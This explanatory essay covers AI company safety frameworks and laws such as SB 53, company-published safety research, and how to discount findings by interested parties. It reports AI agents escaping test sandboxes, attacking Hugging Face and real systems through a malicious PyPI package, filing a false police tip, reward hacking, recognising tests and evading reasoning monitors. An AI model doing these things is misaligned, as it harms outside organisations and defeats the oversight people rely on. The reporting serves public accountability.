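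Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and the new version is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise. The company could truthfully reply that it sets its own thresholds and has not exceeded them, but on that reading the promise is much weaker than it sounded.

### From company policy to law

The frameworks have influenced legislation considerably. GovAI describes them as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In both American states, legislators first passed something stricter:

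| State | Stricter bill | Law that replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047 (2024) would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required outside audits | SB 53 (2025) makes large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents |
| New York | The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, had a similar ban and fines of up to $30 million | The version agreed with the governor that December resembles SB 53, requires incident reports within 72 hours and has fines of up to $3 million |

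Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that regulating AI was a job for the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments that would limit the state's power to act before any harm had happened. After getting some of them, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. A year later it endorsed SB 53.

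SB 53 makes safety frameworks, previously voluntary, mandatory for large developers. If a developer doesn't follow its published framework, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But each company writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague commitment is harder to violate. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

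Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and says it will deal with legal requirements in separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework for California and the EU. Keeping them separate lets the company say more in the voluntary policy than it would want a court to enforce. It also means that breaking the voluntary policy, which is better known, doesn't necessarily break the law.

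The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must write a safety framework, report serious incidents and, in many cases, bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, but Meta refused. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue.

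Stigler's theory predicts that established companies will seek rules that keep out new ones. SB 53 doesn't fit that prediction well, because its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It does favour companies that already had frameworks, since they had to change less than their competitors.

Companies also asked for relief from state law. In 2025 OpenAI urged California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as compliant with the state's rules if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government. It had already asked the White House to override state AI laws. In August 2025, OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped back a political fund with more than $100 million, which later campaigned against the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in February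 2026 to a group that supports candidates in favour of AI regulation. The donation is some evidence that Anthropic's stated support for outside rules is sincere, though it would also benefit if the law held its competitors to standards it already meets.

Federal attempts to override state AI laws, with or without a national rule to replace them, have had limited success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his staff to draft a national law that would override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and in September 2026 Anthropic still listed California's act among the rules it had to follow.

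The frameworks therefore shaped the law, because legislators required companies to do roughly what the leading ones were already doing. It is less clear that they prevented stricter laws. Direct opposition from companies and investors would probably have defeated the ban in SB 1047 even if no company had written a framework. But the frameworks gave both governors a respectable alternative to sign.

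### Evidence of harm avoided

In 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software, including every major operating system and web browser. Only selected partners could use it, for defensive work. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer initially kept from public use altogether. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks, didn't require the company to withhold the model. The decision is to Anthropic's credit, but it isn't evidence that the framework works.

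In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards for general use. When a user asked about certain dangerous subjects, a less capable model answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company set these safeguards to err on the side of blocking so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". The safeguards made Fable 5 less useful, especially for biologists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that they blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Anthropic therefore lost some business in biology but could sell the model sooner for everything else.

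Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 under a US directive on 12 June, three days after launch, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The government had imposed export controls because of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's own process had either missed the technique or judged the risk acceptable. Access returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Even at 99%, someone making 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the company blocked the account first.

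*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to stop blocking harmless questions. The model still refuses work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. If most of the removed blocks were false alarms, the change reduced safety only a little and helped many researchers. To check this, someone outside the company would have to examine a sample of the conversations that Anthropic used to block and now allows.

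The frameworks have also led to unwelcome disclosures. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models took harmful actions, which Anthropic considers unlikely in ordinary use. Partly because of these incidents, the company's August 2026 Risk Report raised from "very low" to "low" its estimate of the risk that a model acting against its developers' intentions would cause a catastrophe. Anthropic might not have published that change without a policy that required regular risk assessments.

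None of this is direct evidence that a framework has prevented an attack. The absence of a catastrophe doesn't prove much either, as with the drone companies' clean record. If AI models without working safeguards caused a catastrophe every 20 years on average, about 90% of two-year periods would still pass without one.

Safeguards on one company's models protect people only if would-be attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. A more informative test would measure how long skilled testers need to get dangerous help from each company's models, and compare that help with what they can get from freely available models without safeguards.

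## Safety research published by AI companies

Most of what the public knows about how AI models behave in safety tests comes from the companies that built them. The longest documents are system cards, which companies publish with new models to describe how they tested them. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 covered violations of the company's usage policy, the model's safety when operating a computer, and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. It also contained Anthropic's first detailed alignment assessment, a search for signs that the model might act against people's intentions.

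Companies also publish experiments. Researchers at Anthropic have studied models that alter records, hide changes to code or mislabel transcripts. This followed earlier work in which leading models resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage in invented scenarios. Several incident reports from 2026 describe misbehaviour that nobody had staged.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one of the more convincing experiments. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments (tasks with automatic scoring) in which its models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems. It would also give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the version of the model from before this training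 and on several of its public models, and none behaved as badly.

That comparison makes it likely that the flawed training caused the misbehaviour. But nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment without the 80 environments. The conclusion also suits the company, which had spent the spring removing such flaws and suspects that this work prevented worse incidents. However, Anthropic disclosed in the same report that it had accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. This mistake could teach a model to hide its real reasoning, and a company that cared only about its image would not have disclosed it.

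### What outsiders can't see

A model that never goes on sale may never get a system card. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

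Outsiders can't inspect how AI companies train their models. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. The company says it fixed these environments before using them again, and that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed its automated warnings, which kept flawed environments in use for longer.

Readers see only the test results that a company chooses to publish. Suppose a dangerous model has a one-in-five chance of passing any one version of a test, and the company tries ten versions. The chance that the model passes at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A reader who sees only the pass can't tell whether the company tried one version or ten.

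### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report unlikely to help the company's sales. It describes Claude models exploiting software flaws, submitting a sensitive form, and working around restrictions on real websites. In one case, a model that couldn't reach a tool on a university's server found a flaw in another program there and used it to run commands. In another, a model queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee.

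The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

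Anthropic's Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip on 18 July, and the company found it on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic then took another nine or ten days to tell the police because it wanted to finish its technical review. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Most of the delay came from poor monitoring, not secrecy. But even before finishing the review, Anthropic could have warned detectives that the tip might be false.

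The police could check this case themselves. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found the tip in their records and confirmed that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The other cases are harder to check because Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly because they asked not to be named and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but the public still has to rely on Anthropic's judgement that the impact was "minimal". Anthropic did notify the government agencies involved, so they can dispute that judgement.

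Anthropic received negative press coverage and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could trust its monitoring. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre who now works at the oversight lab Transluce, called the voluntary disclosure encouraging but said it showed the need for outside verification.

Google, by contrast, disclosed a similar problem only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. In May, its Gemini model had guessed the login details for three real companies' websites during a security test. A count of published incidents therefore partly measures how willing each company is to publish them, and a company with none may still have had some.

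### Anthropic changes its explanation

On 30 July Anthropic reported earlier, more serious incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during cybersecurity tests. It had started looking for such incidents because of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models they had no internet access, but had left the connection open by mistake.

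In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real barely affected the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model was reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed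 based on what the model wrote.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some that it should have included. Staff found a fourth break-in, from January, while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit evaluator, so the prospect of an outside review improved the company's own work before METR began its investigation. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

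Anthropic acknowledged, against its own interest, that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, which is a reason to trust its system cards less. It released the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can dispute its reading of that case. For the other cases, outsiders have to rely on METR. Its agreement with Anthropic initially gave it eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from employees.

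### Models that notice the test

OpenAI disclosed a different weakness in November 2026, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of its Astra model. The system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported more signs that the model recognized when it was being tested. In some tests, the model was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

This makes the good results in the same system card less reassuring. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.10 × 0.5, or 5%. If the next version recognises 80% of them, the measured rate falls to 2%, even though it behaves no better in real use.

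Anthropic had the same difficulty when it recreated the PyPI incident as a simulation. Its newer models still took harmful actions, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the experiment can't show what they would do on the real internet.

To check OpenAI's finding properly, an evaluator would need the company's permission to read the model's full reasoning from the tests. The disclosure gave critics a reason to discount OpenAI's favourable results, but the company probably lost few customers over it. It also protects OpenAI from being accused of concealment if the model later behaves worse in use than in testing.

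### When outsiders examine the same model

In March 2026, METR, an outside organization, published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. Anthropic had given METR an unredacted version of the report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

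At the time, neither METR nor Anthropic knew about the January break-in, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. METR's statement was still accurate, because the break-in happened during testing and without the usual safeguards. But a reviewer can't consider an incident that the company missed.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 separately and reported on 4 August that the model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic had also found that Mythos 5 would attack real systems, but five days before AISI's report it had blamed mostly operational failures. AISI's findings made that explanation less plausible. It had given the model internet access on purpose, so a connection left open by mistake could not explain what happened.

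The Hugging Face incident led to the closest outside look at OpenAI. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. This lets readers distinguish harmless redactions from ones that matter.

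Investigators found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, compared with one or two in earlier accounts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

OpenAI published its own findings on the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found gaps in what the company had disclosed. Some of the disclosures were nevertheless damaging to the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training may have reinforced the behaviour by rewarding agents that exploited flaws when their proper tools failed. One agent had broken into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied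 the answer and received full credit.

OpenAI used the outsiders' assessment in its own analysis, so the two investigations weren't entirely separate. Six days is also a short time to understand 1,200 agents. Still, the outsiders worked on the premises and examined a model the public will never be able to use, which they couldn't have done by reading a system card.

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident earlier in the week that the reports came out, and other states asked questions. This legal scrutiny may discourage other companies from making similar disclosures.

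### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It later said it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations, but gave no details.

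The three disputed this in a four-page letter and in separate posts, which Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes. Their accounts differ:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it.
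- Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor, believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter says that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

They also denied leaking concerns to The Information, a news site, about monitoring an earlier version of Astra. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving METR less access or none.

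Without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, outsiders can't tell who is right. Some of it should be easy to check. For example, if Wang asked the IT department to remove her access, there is probably a record. Both sides could also be partly right, because a company can have a sensible rule about confidential information and enforce it more strictly against employees who have caused it trouble.

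Another dispute about OpenAI's safety staff had arisen in August, when the Financial Times reported that the company had split up the team assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it. TNW repeated the story in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) and later acknowledged that it should have asked the company for comment first. The article is weak evidence that the dismissals were part of a wider pattern.

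Whatever the reason for them, the firings could make other employees cautious about what they tell an evaluator. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing rules on what staff may share with METR. Anthropic published an outline of such rules when it announced that its employees could share confidential information.

### Safetywashing

A safety test may not measure safety, even when a company runs it honestly. Companies have been accused of safetywashing, which means presenting general improvements in capability as progress on safety. Richard Ren and colleagues made the statistical case for this charge in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. They combined each model's results on many capability tests into one score, then measured how closely the results of various safety tests followed that score. Many followed it closely. For example, more capable models did better on a test of whether they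 repeat common misconceptions, so a company could report a safety improvement after only building a bigger model.

A model that makes fewer false statements about medicine is safer for patients, whatever caused the improvement. But customers were already paying for more capable models, so companies would have made the improvement without any safety work.

One remedy is to compare a model's safety score with the score its capability predicts. For example, models of a certain ability might usually score 80% on a safety test. If a company's new model of that ability also scores 80%, the test shows no benefit from the company's safety work. If it scores 90%, safety work is a good candidate to explain the extra ten points.

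Some of Anthropic's more recent tests hold up better against this charge. In its recreation of a flawed cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 did worse than every other model Anthropic tested, including less capable ones, so the results don't simply follow capability. Anthropic also found that adding alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test that wasn't part of the training. This is stronger evidence than a difference between two products because Anthropic changed one part of the training and measured the effect.

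The fall from 80% to 30% is less certain. More capable models may be better at noticing tests, which would improve their scores without improving their behaviour. This form of safetywashing can be unintentional, and comparing the score with the model's general ability may not fully correct for it.

Public scorecards have a similar weakness. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on many indicators, including several safety benchmarks. Those benchmarks could favour companies with stronger models unless the graders allow for capability. The institute is also an interested party, since it campaigns for stricter control of AI. A company can improve its information-sharing grade by answering the institute's survey or endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Even so, no company got more than a C+ overall.

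### Do companies exaggerate the danger or hide it?

Critics make two opposite accusations about AI companies' statements on risk. One is that they play down the dangers to sell their products. The other is that they exaggerate them, either to make the products seem powerful or to win rules that hold back competitors, as Stigler would have expected. The two accusations predict different things:

| Evidence | If a company plays down risk | If a company exaggerates risk |
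|---|---|---|
| Outside tests of the same model | Find more danger than the company reported | Find less danger |
| Corrections to its early reports | Usually make the incident look worse | Usually make it look milder |
| Laws it supports | Few that would restrict its own work | Ones that cost its competitors more |
| Internal documents | Show more worry than its public statements | Show less worry |

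The corrections so far mostly support the first accusation. Anthropic's count of break-ins rose from three to four, and an incident first attributed to a mistake in setting up a test was later attributed to misbehaviour by the model. The Hugging Face attack was also much larger than early accounts suggested. But early reports can be too mild without dishonesty, because companies publish them before they finish investigating. Anthropic said its July analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

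Outside tests had similar results. METR found that Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 4.6 was weaker than its conclusion, and AISI found misbehaviour that a faulty test could not easily explain. Neither found that Anthropic had invented or exaggerated a danger.

The evidence on lobbying is mixed. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought reassuring statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed having the option to slow or pause AI development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But they would stop only if well-funded competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify, and they haven't defined what would start or end a pause. Unless its competitors agree,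 a company gives up very little by supporting a pause on those terms.

Anthropic also used its accounts of the summer's incidents to argue for a coordinated slowdown. A slowdown could suit a company that is ahead, since its competitors would have less chance to catch up. However, the break-ins did happen and some harmed other organisations, so Anthropic didn't need to exaggerate them to make the argument.

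When Anthropic announced that Mythos could find thousands of unknown software flaws, in some cases for less than $50 a run, it was both warning of a danger and advertising a product that security teams would want. The companies that make the software can check whether the flaws exist. If they do, the warning is accurate even if it also brings in customers. If Anthropic hoped such warnings would win it favourable treatment, it was probably disappointed by the government's June order against Fable 5.

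Both accusations could also be true of the same company, which might exaggerate what AI will do in ten years while playing down what its current model does. Claims about current models are easier to check because outsiders can test the models. The best evidence of whether a company is exaggerating its forecasts would be what its leaders tell each other in private, but little of that is public. Legal demands like Alabama's subpoena could reveal some of it.

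## How much to discount a finding produced by an interested party

Outsiders can rarely repeat AI companies' safety tests, so it is hard to measure how much the companies' interests affect their findings. This is easier to measure in drug research, because companies, governments and universities have all run trials of the same medicines. Researchers can sort the results by who paid for the trials and estimate the sponsorship effect, the difference between sponsored studies and comparable independent ones.

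The best-known estimate comes from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. Together they compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The results are risk ratios, where 1 means that industry funding made no difference:

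| What the industry-sponsored studies had | Risk ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored ones would. An earlier version of the review, based on 48 papers, found a ratio of 1.24, according to AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, a summary for family doctors.

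The evidence on harms matters most for safety, but it is the weakest. It came from only four papers, and the range includes both no sponsorship effect and a very large one.

Readers can avoid part of the problem by looking at a study's results and ignoring its conclusions, since the two agreed less often in industry-funded studies. Checking the methods helps less. Industry studies did as well as the others on most standard measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Cochrane concluded that the standard checks could not explain the bias.

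But some of the gap may not be bias. A company that pays only for trials of its most promising drugs will get better results than a university that tests everything.

### The same drugs under different sponsors

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same pairs of drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth sold the antidepressant Effexor, which competed with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, but in only 1 of the 3 with other funding.

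Paroxetine, another antidepressant, is the simplest example of the calculation. In published trials with a tie to the company selling it, 47% of patients on paroxetine improved substantially, compared with 31% on a placebo, a difference of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, a difference of 2 points. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives a sponsorship effect of 14 points for paroxetine against a placebo.

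Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a company's involvement in a trial increased its drug's measured advantage by 49% of the average advantage. The standard errors imply a range of roughly 20% to 78%. Weighting trials by their number of patients reduces the estimate to about a third, and the effect for antipsychotics alone was not statistically significant. A discount of about half is therefore reasonable for antidepressants, but it doesn't apply to every industry, partly because doctors rate depression on a subjective scale, which leaves more room for bias than counting airbag deployments does.

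Most of the sponsorship effect seems to come from trials going unpublished. Sponsored trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well, while for unsponsored drugs the result made little difference. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, Oostrom's data included results for only 23%. If the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones that did come to light, including them would remove between half and 90% of the effect, depending on how many there were. Measurable differences in how companies designed their trials explained only about 4% of it, though that estimate is very imprecise.

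Preregistration should help, because a company that has announced a trial can't pretend it never happened. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance. The sponsorship effect was about 0.22 standard deviations before the change, 0.07 afterwards, and roughly zero among preregistered trials.

This is good evidence that something improved around 2005, but it's less clear that registration was the cause. Only 12% of the sample was preregistered, and the difference between registered and unregistered trials was only marginally significant. Other norms were changing too, and in 2007 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report trial results.

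### Undisclosed ties in social media research

Readers can discount a sponsored study only if the sponsor is named, and in social media research it often isn't. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for, taken money from or collaborated with staff at Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover.

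The researchers found ties to industry in 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers showed any sign of one. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the authors should have disclosed. The true figures are probably higher, because a check against journal editors' CVs found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors.

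This doesn't mean that half the papers are biased. The definition of a tie is broad enough to include someone who once wrote a paper with a Google employee and then studied Facebook. The researchers also didn't test whether papers with ties reached more favourable results.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. This would suit companies that prefer to blame users for misinformation. The researchers couldn't tell whether the companies had changed researchers' interests or had supported people whose interests already suited them.

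Discounting individual papers won't fix gaps in the research. A study of misinformation can be accurate and still leave readers knowing too little about a platform's design, if few people have studied that design.

### How honest studies can give a biased picture

Choosing which question to study is one of several ways to get favourable evidence without falsifying anything. An earlier essay by Bak-Coleman and colleagues gives the example of Coca-Cola, which has funded extensive research on how inactivity contributes to obesity. Inactivity does contribute to obesity, but the research also draws attention away from sugar.

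A company can also make its drug look better by testing it against a less effective alternative, and Oostrom found that sponsors tended to do this. The 49% estimate excludes this advantage because it comes from comparing trials of the same two drugs, so a doctor who reads only a company's own trials may see a larger bias.

The choice of outcome matters just as much. When Twitter studied whether fact-checking notes written by users reduced the spread of misleading posts, it measured sharing only after a note had appeared. By then most of the sharing had happened. If 80% of shares come before the note, and the note halves the rest, the measured reduction will be 50% even though total sharing falls by only 10%.

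Researchers also choose how strong the evidence must be. In one study of whether Facebook improved well-being, Meta's researchers counted a benefit as significant if a result that large would occur by chance less than 10% of the time. Meta's researchers and academics used a stricter test when they studied the 2020 US election together. They estimated that leaving Facebook reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The probability of such a result by chance was 1.5%, but correcting for the number of outcomes raised it to 7.6%, and the researchers treated the effect as not significant. The correction is good practice, but the effect would have counted as significant under the 10% threshold Meta had used for benefits.

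Interested parties also choose what to publish. Facebook employees published a study of a successful measure against hate speech, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no study the company has published of a measure that failed. The medical literature has a similar gap. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of the trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, as did 80% of those with mixed funding. A high success rate isn't suspicious in itself, because companies usually run a large trial only after smaller ones have gone well, but someone who reads only the most cited trials will rarely see a failure.

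The least obvious way to influence a finding is to fund sincere researchers whose methods already suit the funder. Holman and Bruner's *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) describes how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s, many cardiologists believed that suppressing irregular beats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could make the problem worse, and his group judged them by whether patients survived. Other researchers, such as Joel Morganroth, judged them by whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks to measure instead of years.

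Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker test. One of them, Robert Winkle, lost his contracts after he found signs of deadly side effects. Morganroth kept his funding, published a lot and became influential, but he used the same methods as before he took the money. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had already killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

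Holman and Bruner built a computer model to check that this can happen without corrupting anyone. In it, 20 researchers choose between two treatments, one of which works 50% of the time and the other 45%. Each researcher's methods make the treatments look somewhat better or worse than they are. The researchers share their results and update their beliefs rationally. Newcomers copy the methods of existing researchers, and are more likely to copy those who run more experiments.

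A company pays for extra experiments by researchers whose methods favor the worse treatment. The money doesn't change what any researcher believes, but it makes the field less likely to settle on the better treatment because more of the evidence now comes from those methods. For example, if 5 of 20 researchers use such methods and everyone runs 10 experiments a year, those 5 produce a quarter of the evidence. If the company triples their output, they produce half of it, and they also train more of the next generation.

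In the model, a public agency that funded the most productive researchers made things worse, because company money had helped some of them become productive. The agency did better if it ignored the company-funded experiments when choosing whom to support. The model can't show how common the problem is, and the effect disappears if all the researchers use the same methods.

### What one passing test is worth

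The discount for unpublished tests is the easiest to calculate. Suppose that a product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a test passes 90% of safe products and 20% of unsafe ones. If the firm runs the test once and the product passes, the probability that it is safe is

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82%.

Now suppose the firm can run the test three times and publish only a pass. A safe product will pass at least once with probability 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%, and an unsafe one with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. The published report looks the same, but the probability that the product is safe is now 0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 0.488), or 67%.

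| Tests the firm can run | Chance that an unsafe product passes at least once | Probability of safety after a published pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 82% |
| 2 | 36% | 73% |
| 3 | 49% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |

With three tests, a published pass still raises the probability from 50% to 67%. With ten, the probability barely rises. The table assumes the tests are independent. If a product that fails once usually fails again, extra attempts help the firm less.

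The 67% is also an average of very different cases. The probability that the product is safe is 99% if it passed all three tests, 72% if it passed two, and 7% if it passed only one. The firm knows how many tests its product passed. An honest firm whose product passed all three therefore loses a lot from readers' suspicion, and has a good reason to announce its tests before running them.

Readers usually don't know whether a firm is hiding tests. Suppose they think two cases are equally likely: the firm ran one test and would have published any result, or it could run three and publish only a pass. The probability of safety is then 73%.

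Whether the discount matters depends on the decision. In the earlier example, approving a product a year early broke even at a 13.8% chance that the product was unsafe. A single pass, even if honestly reported, leaves an 18% chance, which is too high to justify early approval. Passing both of two preannounced tests leaves a chance of less than 5%, which would justify it.

### When silence counts against a firm

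If a firm could publish a result and doesn't, readers might reasonably assume the worst. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) explains the logic with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in it and can be vague about the number but can't lie. If the seller promises "at least six" apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should expect an empty box.

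The same reasoning applies to crash rates. Suppose four robotaxi companies have 1, 2, 3 and 4 crashes per million miles, and none publishes its rate. Customers assume that each has the average, 2.5. The safest company gains by publishing, and customers then assume a rate of 3 for each of the others. The company with 2 crashes now gains by publishing, which raises the assumed rate for the remaining two to 3.5, so the company with 3 publishes as well. Only the worst company stays silent, and customers can infer from its silence that its rate is the highest.

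Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached a similar result for a salesman who can hide data but can't misreport it. The buyer does best by being extremely sceptical, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. This works only if the buyer can tell that the salesman is withholding something.

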